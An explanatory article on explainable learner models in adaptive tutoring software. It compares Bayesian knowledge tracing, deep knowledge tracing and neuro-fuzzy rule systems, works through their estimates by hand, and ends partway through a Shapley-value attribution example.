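# Explainable learner models in adaptive tutoring: neuro-fuzzy rules, black-box models and what a facilitator can check

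## What a learner model does in an adaptive tutoring system

An adaptive tutoring system is software that sets a learner tasks, checks the answers and uses the learner's record to choose the next task. Schools use such systems to teach algebra, colleges use them for physics and programming, and an Air Force system called Sherlock trained technicians to find faults in avionic equipment. The learner model is the part that estimates, from recorded behaviour, what a learner knows or how the learner is working. The system uses this estimate to choose tasks and to decide when a learner may move on from a skill.

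Most platforms also have a facilitator, such as a teacher, tutor, trainer or aide, who supervises the learners and may overrule the software. To overrule it sensibly, the facilitator needs some idea of how the system arrived at its estimate. Research on explainable learner models is largely about how to give facilitators that understanding and whether it helps.

### The tutoring loop

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, and the inner loop runs once per step within the task. If the task is to solve 2.34x − 19.01 = 23.44, each line of working the learner enters is a step, which the software can record and mark right or wrong. The software cannot observe what the learner knows, so the learner model must infer from these lines whether the learner can, say, move a constant across the equals sign.

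That inference depends on a skill map, a table of which skill each task or step is supposed to practise. People draw up the map and can get it wrong. VanLehn described testing it by plotting how long learners take each time they use a given skill. The curve should fall smoothly, and a jump in the middle is a sign that the map does not match how learners divide up the subject. Most developers lack the resources for such studies, so they usually decide how finely to divide the skills based on their teaching aims.

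After each answer, the system looks up the skill in the map, and the learner model raises or lowers its estimate for that skill. The system then picks another task or stops teaching the skill.

Some systems need only a simple learner model to choose the next task. VanLehn found four common ways of making this choice. Some systems let the learner choose from a menu. Others follow a fixed order, so the learner model can be just a pointer to the next item. Under mastery learning, the system keeps assigning tasks from a unit until the learner has mastered it. The most elaborate systems compare the skills in each task with estimates of the learner's mastery, and might assign a problem that combines many mastered skills with two unmastered ones.

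### Estimate, choice of task and mastery decision

When a facilitator asks why a learner is still doing division problems, the reason may lie in the estimate, the choice of task or the decision about mastery, and each needs its own explanation. The estimate is a number for one learner and one skill. To choose a task, the system applies a selection rule to its estimates for many skills and its stock of problems. To decide on mastery, it compares an estimate with the mastery threshold, the value at which it treats a skill as learned and moves on.

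A tutor's estimate of a learner's skills may only partly determine the work it assigns. In *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 164 middle-school students who had used an equation-solving tutor. On simplifying a division, students took 18.3 steps on average, and 9.8 of those came after they had met the criterion for mastery, so a low estimate cannot account for the extra steps. Basic skills tend to recur at the end of an equation, so students practise them again in problems chosen for other skills. Xia and colleagues also simulated several rules for selecting problems, using the same kind of estimates. One rule chose the easiest problem that still contained an unmastered skill and another chose the hardest, so two learners with identical estimates could receive quite different work.

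Some tutors use an open learner model, which shows learners the estimates of their own skills, and let them pick the skill while the software picks the problem. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, simulated learners who chose skills in different ways. Those who always chose the skill whose estimate would fall least after a bad result did the most practice on skills they had already mastered. Limiting the choice of skill or problem reduced this unnecessary practice for such learners but made little difference to those who already chose efficiently.

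Developers have long favoured a mastery threshold of 0.95. Corbett and Anderson (1992) used it in a Lisp tutor, described in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, and Noh and colleagues still used it in 2026. The figure is a convention. A learner at 0.94 gets another exercise and one at 0.95 does not, although the difference between them is unimportant. Some platforms make this decision without an estimate. *Challenges to Applying Performance Factor Analysis to Existing Learning Systems* (Maier, Baker and Stalzer, 2021) reports that most commercial systems use either Bayesian knowledge tracing or a simpler rule, such as three correct answers in a row.

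### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating from a learner's past answers how likely the next answer is to be right. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is the simplest readable way of doing it. The model assumes that a learner either has or has not learned a skill, and that nobody forgets a skill once learned. It outputs the probability that the learner has learned it, and needs four parameters per skill:

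- **start**: the probability that the learner knows the skill before the first task;
- **learn**: the probability that a learner who does not know the skill picks it up from one practice opportunity;
- **guess**: the probability of a right answer from a learner who does not know the skill;
- **slip**: the probability of a wrong answer from a learner who does.

The model updates its current estimate, θ, in two stages. It first uses Bayes' rule to turn θ into q, the probability that the learner already knew the skill, given the answer.

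After a correct answer: q = (1 − slip) × θ / [(1 − slip) × θ + guess × (1 − θ)]

After a wrong answer: q = slip × θ / [slip × θ + (1 − guess) × (1 − θ)]

The second stage allows for what the learner may have picked up from the task itself:

θ′ = q + learn × (1 − q)

For example, a learner might have θ = 0.4, with slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and learn 0.15. The learner can answer correctly by knowing the skill and not slipping, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or by not knowing it and guessing correctly, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. After a right answer, the probability q that the learner knew the skill is therefore 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Adding the chance of learning gives a new estimate of 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.79. The learner can answer wrongly by slipping, which has probability 0.04, or by not knowing the skill and guessing wrong, which has probability 0.48. After a wrong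 answer, q is therefore about 0.08 and the new estimate is about 0.22.

A second right answer raises the estimate from 0.79 to just over 0.95, and the system marks the skill as mastered after two tasks. A learner who gets the first task wrong needs three right answers afterwards, which raise the estimate from 0.22 to 0.62, then 0.90, then 0.98. That learner needs four tasks instead of two.

A facilitator with the list of answers and the four parameters could check all of this on a pocket calculator and test other assumptions. If learners often got the exercise right by luck, with a guess rate of 0.4, the first right answer would raise the estimate only to 0.66.

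The standard settings that Xia and colleagues took from a working tutor are start 0.25, learn 0.2, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1, the same for every skill. With these, three right answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.68, 0.92 and 0.99, so for a learner who makes no mistakes the model gives the same result as the three-in-a-row rule. But if a learner gets two answers right and then one wrong, the estimate drops back to 0.68, and two more right answers are enough for mastery, whereas the three-in-a-row rule would require three.

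The guess and slip parameters mean what their names suggest only within limits. If a fitting program set guess higher than 1 − slip, the model would predict more correct answers from people who lacked the skill than from people who had it, and a right answer would lower its estimate that a learner had the skill. *StanBKT* (2026), which presents software for estimating the parameters, prevents this by restricting both to between 0 and 0.5.

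### Two other ways of tracing knowledge

Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009) introduced performance factors analysis (PFA), which counts a learner's past successes and failures on each skill. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds a starting value for the skill and converts the total into a probability of success. Because the weights can be inspected, Maier and colleagues could see that, in data from a sixth-grade mathematics product, 6 rarely practised skills out of 64 had a negative weight for success, so a right answer lowered the prediction.

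Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) does not use named quantities. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one input to the next, on long records of answers. Each input encodes which exercise the learner attempted and whether the answer was right. The network combines it with its hidden state, a list of 200 numbers that summarises the learner's record so far. It then uses the updated hidden state to compute a probability of success on every exercise in the collection. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit the answers that learners went on to give. DKT does not need a skill map, which saves experts a good deal of labour. To choose a task, the system can run the network on each possible next exercise and compare the predicted results. But none of the 200 numbers represents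 a skill such as fractions or division, or gives a probability of mastery.

The lack of such a probability matters when the system has to decide whether to stop. In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) had BKT, PFA and DKT each teach 1,000 simulated learners, who had two skills to master and four tasks to practise them on. For DKT, the researchers had to build a stopping rule from its predicted success rates. BKT and PFA never stopped before the learner had reached mastery. DKT stopped too early in 24% of runs, and in most runs it had not stopped when the researchers ended the session at 30 tasks. The experiment was small, with training data from only 500 simulated learners, and neural networks do better with more. The result is therefore better evidence that the missing estimate matters than of how DKT would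 perform on a large platform.

### What a wrong estimate costs

If the system underestimates a learner's skill, it keeps them on material they already know when they could be learning something new, and if it overestimates the skill, it moves them on to later tasks that require it before they have learned it.

Corbett and Anderson found signs of both errors in their Lisp tutor. Twenty-five students worked through 40 required exercises, then as many extra ones (from 1 to 49) as the tutor needed to bring every skill to 0.95. Students who needed more extra exercises did worse on a later quiz (a correlation of −0.44), even though BKT predicted performance inside the tutor fairly well. If 0.95 had meant the same for everyone, the number of extra exercises should not have predicted quiz scores. Part of the correlation may come from the quiz's different programming environment and from differences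 in how students study. But the model also applied the same four parameters to every student, so Corbett and Anderson suspected that it overestimated struggling students and underestimated quick ones. Some students may also have got through the early exercises with an everyday notion of a list that no longer worked once lists contained other lists. The estimate would not show such a difference, since it had reached at least 0.95 for every student.

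These errors may affect some learners more than others. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) found in simulations that knowledge tracing was considerably more equitable than giving every learner the same amount of practice, but still inequitable when the underlying model was inaccurate. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered learners who may get a word problem wrong because they have trouble reading it. BKT has no parameter for reading difficulty.

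A facilitator also cannot assume that a learner who has moved on has met the threshold. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) examined logs from a large trial of an algebra tutor and found that students frequently left sections without demonstrating mastery.

### What counts as an explanation

DKT is a black-box model, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. The boundary between black-box and interpretable models is not always clear. Khalid and colleagues count BKT as interpretable because it gives an explicit estimate of ability for each skill. Zapata-Rivera and Arslan, in *Learner Modeling Interpretability and Explainability in Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, classify models by how well experts can follow their inner workings, and put BKT in a middle, "grey-box" group with fuzzy logic.

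Developers can use a separate method after training to explain a black-box model's output. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it can be clear and plausible but still wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that determined the output. Suppose a dashboard attributes a low estimate to two wrong answers on fractions, but the network's estimate depended on a long run of exercises in another topic. A facilitator who responds to this unfaithful explanation with a fractions lesson is addressing the wrong problem. Readable models can also produce misleading explanations. For example, the message that a learner "needs more division" is misleading if the system chose a problem for another skill and the problem happened to include division steps.

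There are three main views on how to make a learner model's estimates understandable to people. The first is that designers should build the model from readable rules from the start, as in neuro-fuzzy systems, which are networks of IF-THEN rules whose parameters are learned from data. The second is that they should use a black-box model where it predicts better and explain its output afterwards. The third is that a model's inner workings matter less than its use, so any learner model should be judged by what teachers and learners can do with it.

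## The case for rules that can be read: how a neuro-fuzzy learner model works

Supporters of readable models point out that a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful to the model. When a learner model consists of rules that a teacher can read, the calculation that produces an estimate is also its explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026) make this case for machine learning in general in *KANFIS*. They note that researchers often question the faithfulness of post-hoc methods, and they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that reliable transparency requires models that are interpretable by design.

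Bayesian knowledge tracing already meets much of this demand, but its only evidence is whether each answer was right. Teachers also notice how many hints a learner asks for, how long they pause and whether they try an idea before asking. Teachers describe these things in loose words, such as "few hints" or "rather slow", and a neuro-fuzzy system uses such words in its rules. A typical rule is "IF accuracy is high AND hints are few THEN mastery is strong". The system attaches numbers to each word so that a computer can apply the rule and adjust it to data.

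Supporters add that a neuro-fuzzy system lets designers use both teachers' knowledge and data. In *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, Hostetter and Chi (2025) write that deep neural networks can typically use only what they extract from large amounts of data, while a neuro-fuzzy network can also start from rules written by an expert. They hold that neuro-fuzzy networks need fewer examples and perform as well as conventional neural networks. In support, they cite proofs that these networks are universal function approximators, meaning that with enough rules they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. That may take more rules than a teacher can read, since nine rules are manageable but nine thousand are not.

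### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If "few hints" means two or fewer per problem, a learner who averages 2.0 belongs to the set and one who averages 2.1 does not. The mastery threshold has the same defect. A fuzzy set, which Zadeh introduced in 1965, removes the sharp boundary by letting a value belong to the set to a degree between 0 and 1. *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* (Jang and Sun, 1995) gives the example of an "appropriate number of courses" for a student in a semester. The number four belongs to this set fully, three to degree 0.8, six to 0.5 and eight to 0.1. The function that assigns these degrees is the set's membership function.

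A membership degree measures how well a word describes a value, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose a learner has answered 70% of recent questions correctly and belongs to the set HIGH accuracy to degree 0.75. The accuracy is known to be exactly 0.7, and the 0.75 measures how well "high" describes it, not the chance that it is high. Bayesian knowledge tracing, by contrast, estimates a probability.

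The example in the rest of this section uses two measurements, each with two sets. Accuracy is the share of a learner's recent answers that were right:

- HIGH is 0 for any accuracy up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.8 and stays there.
- LOW is the complement of HIGH, so LOW = 1 − HIGH.

Hints are the average number that the learner requests per problem:

- FEW is 1 at no hints and falls in a straight line to 0 at four hints.
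- MANY is the complement of FEW, so MANY = 1 − FEW.

Jang and Sun concede that the choice of where to draw these lines is subjective and that two people may draw the set for the same word quite differently. In a learner model this is partly an advantage, because the choice is visible. A teacher who thinks 80% is an ordinary score on easy exercises can object to the point at which HIGH reaches 1.

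The sets must also leave no gaps. Hostetter and Chi describe this requirement, called ε-completeness. At least one label must apply to every likely value to more than some minimum degree. Complementary sets always meet it, since one of the two degrees is at least 0.5. But if a course author drew FEW to end at two hints and MANY to begin at three, no rule about hints would apply to a learner who averaged 2.5, and the model would have no basis for an estimate.

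### From measurements to an estimate in five steps

Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, arranged fuzzy rules as a network, so that methods for training neural networks could adjust them. The name stands for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, and ANFIS became a standard design for neuro-fuzzy models. Its network has five layers, each of which carries out one step of the calculation. The example has four rules, each with a number between 0 and 1 as its output:

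- IF accuracy is HIGH and hints are FEW, THEN the estimate is 0.9.
- IF accuracy is HIGH and hints are MANY, THEN the estimate is 0.5.
- IF accuracy is LOW and hints are FEW, THEN the estimate is 0.4.
- IF accuracy is LOW and hints are MANY, THEN the estimate is 0.1.

Take a learner with an accuracy of 0.7 who requests one hint per problem.

1. **Membership degrees.** The first layer works out how well each label fits. HIGH is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.75, so LOW is 0.25. FEW is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so MANY is 0.25.
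2. **Firing strengths.** The second layer multiplies the degrees of each rule's conditions. The product is the rule's firing strength, the degree to which its conditions hold for this learner. For HIGH and FEW it is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. For HIGH and MANY it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, for LOW and FEW it is also 0.1875, and for LOW and MANY it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.
3. **Normalisation.** The third layer divides each firing strength by the sum of all four, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as weights. In this example the sum is already 1, so nothing changes.
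4. **Rule outputs.** The fourth layer multiplies each rule's output by its weight. The first rule contributes 0.9 × 0.5625, or about 0.506.
5. **Sum.** The fifth layer adds up the contributions: 0.506 + 0.094 + 0.075 + 0.006 = 0.681.

If the same learner had requested three hints per problem, FEW would be 0.25 and MANY 0.75, and the estimate would be 0.494. The table shows both cases.

| Rule | Output | Firing strength, 1 hint | Contribution, 1 hint | Firing strength, 3 hints | Contribution, 3 hints |
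|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH and FEW | 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.506 | 0.1875 | 0.169 |
| HIGH and MANY | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.094 | 0.5625 | 0.281 |
| LOW and FEW | 0.4 | 0.1875 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.025 |
| LOW and MANY | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.006 | 0.1875 | 0.019 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.681 | 1 | 0.494 |

Normalisation does affect the estimate when the designer computes firing strengths differently. Many fuzzy systems take the smaller of the two degrees instead of their product. The four strengths for the one-hint learner would then be 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5, and the estimate after normalisation would be 0.617. The wording of the rules would be the same, so a reader who wants to reproduce an estimate needs to know how the system computes "and" as well as what the rules are.

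The estimate is also a weighted average of the four rule outputs, so it can never go above 0.9 or below 0.1. No learner could reach the customary mastery threshold of 0.95. The estimate is a score on a scale that the rule outputs define, and a designer has to choose a threshold that suits that scale.

### What a reader can trace and dispute

A teacher can see from the table why the three-hint learner's estimate is only 0.494. More than half of the estimate comes from the rule for HIGH accuracy and MANY hints, whose output is 0.5. With one hint, most of it came from the rule for HIGH accuracy and FEW hints, whose output is 0.9. The teacher can also work out that, at this accuracy, each extra hint per problem lowers the estimate by about 0.094 up to four hints, and that further hints make no difference.

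Working through cases shows some less obvious consequences of the rules. A learner who answers everything correctly but requests three hints per problem gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is lower than the 0.681 for the learner who answers 70% correctly with one hint. Some teachers would accept this because a learner who needs three hints cannot yet do the problem alone. Others would say that a learner who reads the hints and then gets everything right is studying properly.

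The two groups disagree about what a request for help is evidence of, and a reader of the rules can trace that disagreement to one number, the output of 0.5 for HIGH and MANY. A teacher who regards hint use as diligence might raise it to 0.8, which would raise the estimate for the three-hint learner from 0.494 to 0.663 and for the one-hint learner from 0.681 to 0.738. Another teacher might keep the rule but consider four hints per problem normal for this course. If FEW reached 0 only at eight hints, the three-hint learner's estimate would be 0.634. The learner might also be clicking through the hints until the last one gives the answer away. Neither change would address that, because the model has no input, such as the time between requests, that distinguishes reading hints from skipping through them. The teacher can see this from the list of the model's two inputs.

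A teacher could not have this argument about a deep knowledge tracing network, because no single number in its hidden state represents how it treats hints. A readable rule can still be wrong, but a teacher has a chance to notice the error. The output of 0.5 is a guess until somebody compares it with what such learners can do later, for example on a test without hints.

### How training adjusts the rules

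Training needs records of learners for whom the right answer is known, such as a later test score. It compares the model's estimates with those answers and changes the model's numbers to bring the estimates closer. The numbers that can change are the rule outputs and the points that fix the shape of each fuzzy set. ANFIS treats these two groups differently, and Jang and Sun describe the method as two passes that the program repeats many times.

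In the forward pass, the program holds the sets fixed, which also fixes every learner's firing strengths. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the four outputs, so least squares, a standard statistical method, can directly find the outputs that give the smallest total squared error. If every learner fell wholly under one rule, least squares would set each rule's output to the average later score of the learners under that rule. Most learners fall partly under several rules, so each counts towards several averages, in proportion to the firing strengths. If learners with high accuracy and many hints scored about 0.8 on the later test, the disputed output would move from 0.5 towards 0.8, which would support the teachers who see hint use as diligence.

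In the backward pass, the program holds the rule outputs fixed and shifts the sets. It calculates how the error would change if each point moved slightly, then moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Suppose the three-hint learner scored 0.8 on the later test, against an estimate of 0.494. Moving the point at which FEW reaches 0 from four hints to five would raise the estimate to 0.55 and reduce the error for this learner. The same move may increase the error for other learners, so the step depends on the total error across learners. Straight-line sets have corners where this calculation fails, which is one reason for using smooth curves instead. Jang and Sun use a bell-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers, for its centre, width and steepness.

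The combination is much faster than gradient descent alone. In Jang and Sun's own test, on predicting an artificial, chaotic series of numbers, training would have taken ten times as long without least squares.

The more numbers training has to set, the more data it needs. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on the version of ANFIS in the MATLAB software, recommends at least as many training examples as adjustable numbers. The example model has eight adjustable numbers (four points and four rule outputs), so even one class would provide enough records by this standard, although a teacher would be unwise to trust averages based on one or two learners per rule. Designers usually keep some records out of training to use as validation data. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the documentation for the same software, explains that errors on these records can reveal overfitting, where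 a model has learned peculiarities of its training records that do not recur in others.

People can inspect the numbers a neuro-fuzzy system learns in training, which is the main basis for the claim that it can learn without becoming a black box. But neither of the two training passes uses the English meaning of a label such as FEW, so training can shift the fuzzy set until its label misleads. The number of rules also grows quickly as designers add measurements.

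### Rules that teachers write

Teachers often write the rules for a learner model, and some systems use no training data. *AI Tutor* (Szczepański, Gapiński and Marciniak) describes a six-day online introduction to machine learning that 89 computer science students took as part of a course on artificial intelligence. Three fuzzy controllers adapted the course, each a set of fuzzy rules that produces one output. Each controller had two inputs, each labelled low, medium or high, which makes nine rules per controller.

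The first controller estimated competence from a student's score on a test taken before the course ("knowledge") and scores on tests after each unit ("skill"). The rules gave skill more weight. Low knowledge with high skill gave medium competence, but high knowledge with low skill gave low competence. If competence reached 0.8, the student could take the units in any order and skip the compulsory reviews. Otherwise the student had to follow the fixed sequence.

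Szczepański and colleagues published a sample of results that can be checked against the rules. One student scored 0.40 on the initial test and full marks on the unit tests. The controller put this student's competence at 0.63, so the sequence stayed fixed. Another student, who scored 0.60 on the initial test and 0.80 on the unit tests, got a competence of 0.89 and free access. Under three of the rules, a student with low knowledge gets low or at most medium competence, whatever their skill. A student who started the course knowing little could therefore not earn free access by doing well in it. The teachers may have wanted this, since they meant free access for students who were already advanced, or they may not have noticed it. Either way, a colleague could find it by reading the nine lines of the rule table and change it by editing one or two.

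Someone who reads only the rules of the second controller will miss a judgement built into one of its inputs. The controller estimates disengagement from the time left before the final test and from "learning quality". Its nine rules look as plain as those for competence, but learning quality is calculated by a formula that adds the number of interactive exercises completed to twice the average time spent on each piece of content, subtracts the number of pieces not visited and divides by three. Szczepański and colleagues refined the formula on data from earlier courses, and they had a good reason to merge the three measurements, because separate inputs could have required 81 rules. But the doubled weight on time is a judgement about learners, as debatable as any rule, and it counts against fast readers.

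The third controller combines competence and disengagement to decide whether the final test should reuse questions from the unit tests or use new ones. A student with competence 0.90 but disengagement 0.84 got new questions because the rule for high disengagement and high competence gives a medium result, which was enough to cross the 0.5 cut-off.

The course offers little evidence that the rules are right. Szczepański and colleagues report that the results met the teachers' expectations, but the controllers were built to reflect those same teachers' knowledge and experience. The researchers plan a study of effectiveness and acknowledge that nine rules may not cover every pattern of student behaviour. The course does show that teachers can produce a working model of this kind without training records, which a new course does not have.

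Teachers cannot always put their judgement into rules, however. They may recognise that one student is working superficially and another is not, without being able to say why. In *Student modeling using fuzzy logic and neural networks*, Stathacopoulou set the weights of her neural network to match teachers' rules when they could state them, and trained the weights on examples the teachers had sorted when they could not. *Neuro-fuzzy knowledge processing in intelligent learning environments for improved student diagnosis*, a journal article on the approach, describes the aim as a model that can to some extent "imitate" teachers.

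The setting was "Vectors in Physics and Mathematics", a secondary-school program in which students draw the forces acting on objects such as a box on a table. A "test" button shows how the box would move under those forces, and a "reality" button shows the correct forces. Five experienced teachers chose to assess, on a five-label scale, whether a student tended to learn in a deep or a surface way. They named three kinds of evidence: how often the student tested ideas or compared them with reality, how often the student consulted the dictionary or stopped to think, and how fast the student carried out experiments. These teachers took consulting a reference and pausing as evidence of how a student was trying to understand the material, whereas the rules in the worked example count hints as a sign of missing knowledge.

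The teachers then fixed the sets using logs from 18 real students. Every student had pressed each of the two buttons at least once, so a total of two presses was uninformative. Three or four presses counted largely as "seldom", and between four and five the label shifted gradually to "sometimes". This step gives the labels a meaning in that program, and a teacher could repeat it for another class with a list of button counts.

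To train and test the model, Stathacopoulou generated simulated students and had the teachers classify them. The model agreed with the teachers in 94% of test cases on average. She compared it with an ordinary neural network and with a network based on ANFIS, using three kinds of test case:

| Test cases | Stathacopoulou's model | ANFIS-type network | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut behaviour | 100% | 100% | 84% |
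| Behaviour on the border between two labels | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| Borderline behaviour on which ordinary rules could conflict | 86% | 63% | 80% |

Both networks built on fuzzy sets did well where the teachers' labels applied clearly or nearly so. They differed in cases where ordinary IF-THEN rules might give conflicting results, and there the ANFIS-type network did worse than the plain neural network. A rule-based structure therefore does not guarantee good assessments in hard cases, and two neuro-fuzzy systems with the same inputs can differ considerably on them.

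The 94% measures agreement with five teachers about simulated students. It shows that the model can copy the teachers' judgement, which is an achievement when they cannot state the rule behind it. But if they were wrong about what pausing means, the model would reproduce their error. Stathacopoulou also tried the model in a classroom, with an experienced physics teacher and 49 students, and reports satisfactory results. For a model that estimates what learners know, at least, a later test score, as in the training example above, would be a more independent standard than teachers' opinions. There is no equally obvious test for whether someone learns in a "deep" way.

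### Rules learned wholly from data

At the other end, designers leave the rules to the program. They choose the measurements and the number of sets for each, and the software writes a rule for every combination of labels. In MATLAB's standard routine for this, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, all the rule outputs start at zero, so the rules' conclusions come entirely from training. Another routine finds clusters of similar records and makes rules from them.

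Hostetter and Chi report that hand design by experts has become less common and that research now favours data-driven methods. Unlike ANFIS, their method changes the rules' conditions during training as well as the numbers. It starts with a random network and adds a new label, which they call a "vague" symbol, when no existing label describes a value. They tested it on the video game DOOM, where no expert had to explain what the labels meant.

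A learner model built in this way may well contain better rules than a teacher would write, because the records of thousands of learners could correct teachers' mistaken ideas about hints. But teachers who write a rule, such as that low knowledge caps competence, can give their reasons or withdraw it when a colleague disputes it. Nobody had a reason for a rule the program produced, such as "IF accuracy is LOW and hints are MANY THEN the estimate is 0.6", so a reader has to invent one. Perhaps learners who struggle and keep asking for help do improve, or perhaps the platform gave them an easier test.

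Yong and colleagues had to supply such reasons for their own model, which they trained to predict the output of a power plant. They list its six most important rules and give each a physical interpretation with a reference to the engineering literature. One rule lowers the predicted output when the air temperature is high, which they explain by noting that hot air is less dense and so reduces the flow through the turbine. The match with known physics is good evidence that the rules make sense, but this kind of check requires established laws to compare the rules against, and teaching has fewer of them.

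Many designers therefore combine the two sources. People supply the initial rules and training fine-tunes the sets, as Jang (1991) proposed in *Fuzzy Modeling Using Generalized Neural Networks and Kalman Filter Algorithm*. In a learner model, this lets a teacher compare the numbers before and after training. If the output for HIGH and MANY has moved from 0.5 to 0.8, the change is a finding about learners, which the teacher can accept or question.

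### Rule outputs in words and rule outputs as formulas

Neuro-fuzzy systems also differ in what follows THEN in their rules. In a Mamdani system, the output is another fuzzy set with a label, such as "competence is medium". The system is named after the engineer who used fuzzy rules, taken from experienced operators, to control a steam engine and boiler. The form suits rules that people state in words, which is why Szczepański and colleagues chose it.

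The rules are easy to read because they use words, but the arithmetic is harder to follow than in the worked example. Each rule's output is a shape on a graph, for instance a trapezium over the middle of the competence scale. The program cuts this shape off at the height of the rule's firing strength, merges the cut-off shapes of all the rules and takes the centre of gravity of the result as the final number. Jang and Sun list several other ways to get a number from the merged shape, such as taking the middle of its highest part, and note that there is no rigorous way to analyse them except by experiment. A teacher can see which rules applied and how strongly, but would probably struggle to check the final number by hand.

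The number can also look more precise than it is. Of the twelve students in the published sample from the machine learning course, five had a competence of 0.63 or 0.64, although their initial test scores ranged from 0 to 0.60 and their unit test scores from 0.65 to 1.00. The model had classified all five as "medium", and the decimal is roughly the centre of that set. A facilitator would learn more about these students from the word "medium" than from the number.

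In a Takagi-Sugeno system, each rule's output is a formula that contains the measurements. Takagi, Sugeno and Kang developed this form to generate rules from data systematically, and ANFIS usually uses it. The first rule of the example might become "IF accuracy is HIGH and hints are FEW, THEN the estimate is 0.6 + 0.4 × accuracy − 0.05 × hints". For the learner with accuracy 0.7 and one hint, this rule would output 0.83, which the system would then weight by the firing strength as before.

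Each hint now affects the estimate by changing both how strongly each rule fires and what it outputs. To find the effect of one more hint, a reader has to work through four formulas and four firing strengths. The weights can also be hard to interpret, because least squares chooses them all together to reduce the total error. Hints could have a negative weight in one rule and a positive weight in the next, and neither would be a finding about hints. *X-Fuzz* (Ferdaus, Dam and colleagues, 2024) blames these linear formulas for the lack of transparency in most existing neuro-fuzzy systems that learn from streaming data.

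Designers accept the formulas because they fit data well. In Jang and Sun's test on the chaotic series, ANFIS had four inputs with two sets each, which gave 16 rules. Its score on a standard index of prediction error was 0.007, against 0.02 for an ordinary neural network with about 540 adjustable numbers. ANFIS had only 104, of which 80 were in the formulas, five to each rule, and 24 described the sets that the labels refer to. Someone who read the rules' conditions, such as "IF the first value is small and the second is large", would therefore have seen the part of the model with the fewest numbers. The series was also a mathematical construction without noise, so the result is weak evidence about learners, whose answers depend on luck and mood as well as skill.

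Rules with a constant output, like the four in the worked example, avoid both difficulties. Jang and Sun treat them as a special case of Mamdani rules, with the output set reduced to a single point, and also of Takagi-Sugeno rules, with the formula reduced to one number. The estimate still changes smoothly with a learner's accuracy or hint use, provided that neighbouring sets overlap enough. However, constant outputs fit the data somewhat less closely. If the four constants cannot match the learners' later results, the designer can keep this form of rule and divide accuracy or hint use into three or four sets, but every extra set adds rules for the teacher to read.

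## The case for a black-box model explained afterwards

The four rules reduce a learner's record to two averages, which discard the order of events. A learner who got five questions wrong and then five right has the same accuracy as one who did the reverse, though the first is probably improving and the second may have forgotten something or met harder material. A designer could add measurements for the trend, the time since the last practice and results on related skills, but each one multiplies the number of rules. Supporters of black-box models argue that long records contain many such patterns and that nobody can list them all in advance. In a course with 100 skills, each answer is one of 200 possible events, right or wrong on each skill, so six answers in a row can form 64 trillion sequences. A neural network can learn from the records which sequences matter.

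Wu, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning*, provide some evidence that runs of consecutive answers carry information that single answers lack. Their model, PLKT, predicts a learner's next answer by weighing pieces of the learner's record. It predicted worse when each piece was a single answer than when it could also weigh runs of answers. It did best with runs of up to five answers on one set of school mathematics records and up to six on another. Bayesian knowledge tracing also responds to the order of answers, but only within one skill, so it ignores what a learner's work on fractions suggests about ratios.

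Facilitators rarely want to understand a whole model. They usually want to know why a learner got a particular estimate that day, and the learner wants to know what to do about it. Designers can use an explanation method separate from the model to answer each question in a form that suits it, and they can replace the model with a better one without teaching everybody a new set of rules. If the black-box model also predicts better, which is disputed, learners get better-chosen tasks.

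The two main kinds of post-hoc explanation are feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. The four-rule model is convenient for trying them out because a reader who knows its rules can compare the explanation with what the model does. In this example, the explaining method has no access to the rules and can use only the estimates the model gives for chosen values of accuracy and number of hints.

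### Feature attribution by Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each measurement a signed number for its contribution to the model's output. In the usual form, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines, the numbers add up to the difference between that output and a reference output. The reference can be an average output or the output for a chosen comparison case.

For the learner with an accuracy of 0.7 and one hint per problem, the estimate was 0.681. Let the reference be a learner with an accuracy of 0.5 and two hints, for whom the rules give 0.3625. The method has to divide the gap of 0.319 between accuracy and hints. To do so, it runs the model on every mixture of the two learners:

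| Accuracy | Hints per problem | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 2 (reference) | 0.3625 |
| 0.7 (learner) | 2 (reference) | 0.5875 |
| 0.5 (reference) | 1 (learner) | 0.4438 |
| 0.7 (learner) | 1 (learner) | 0.6813 |

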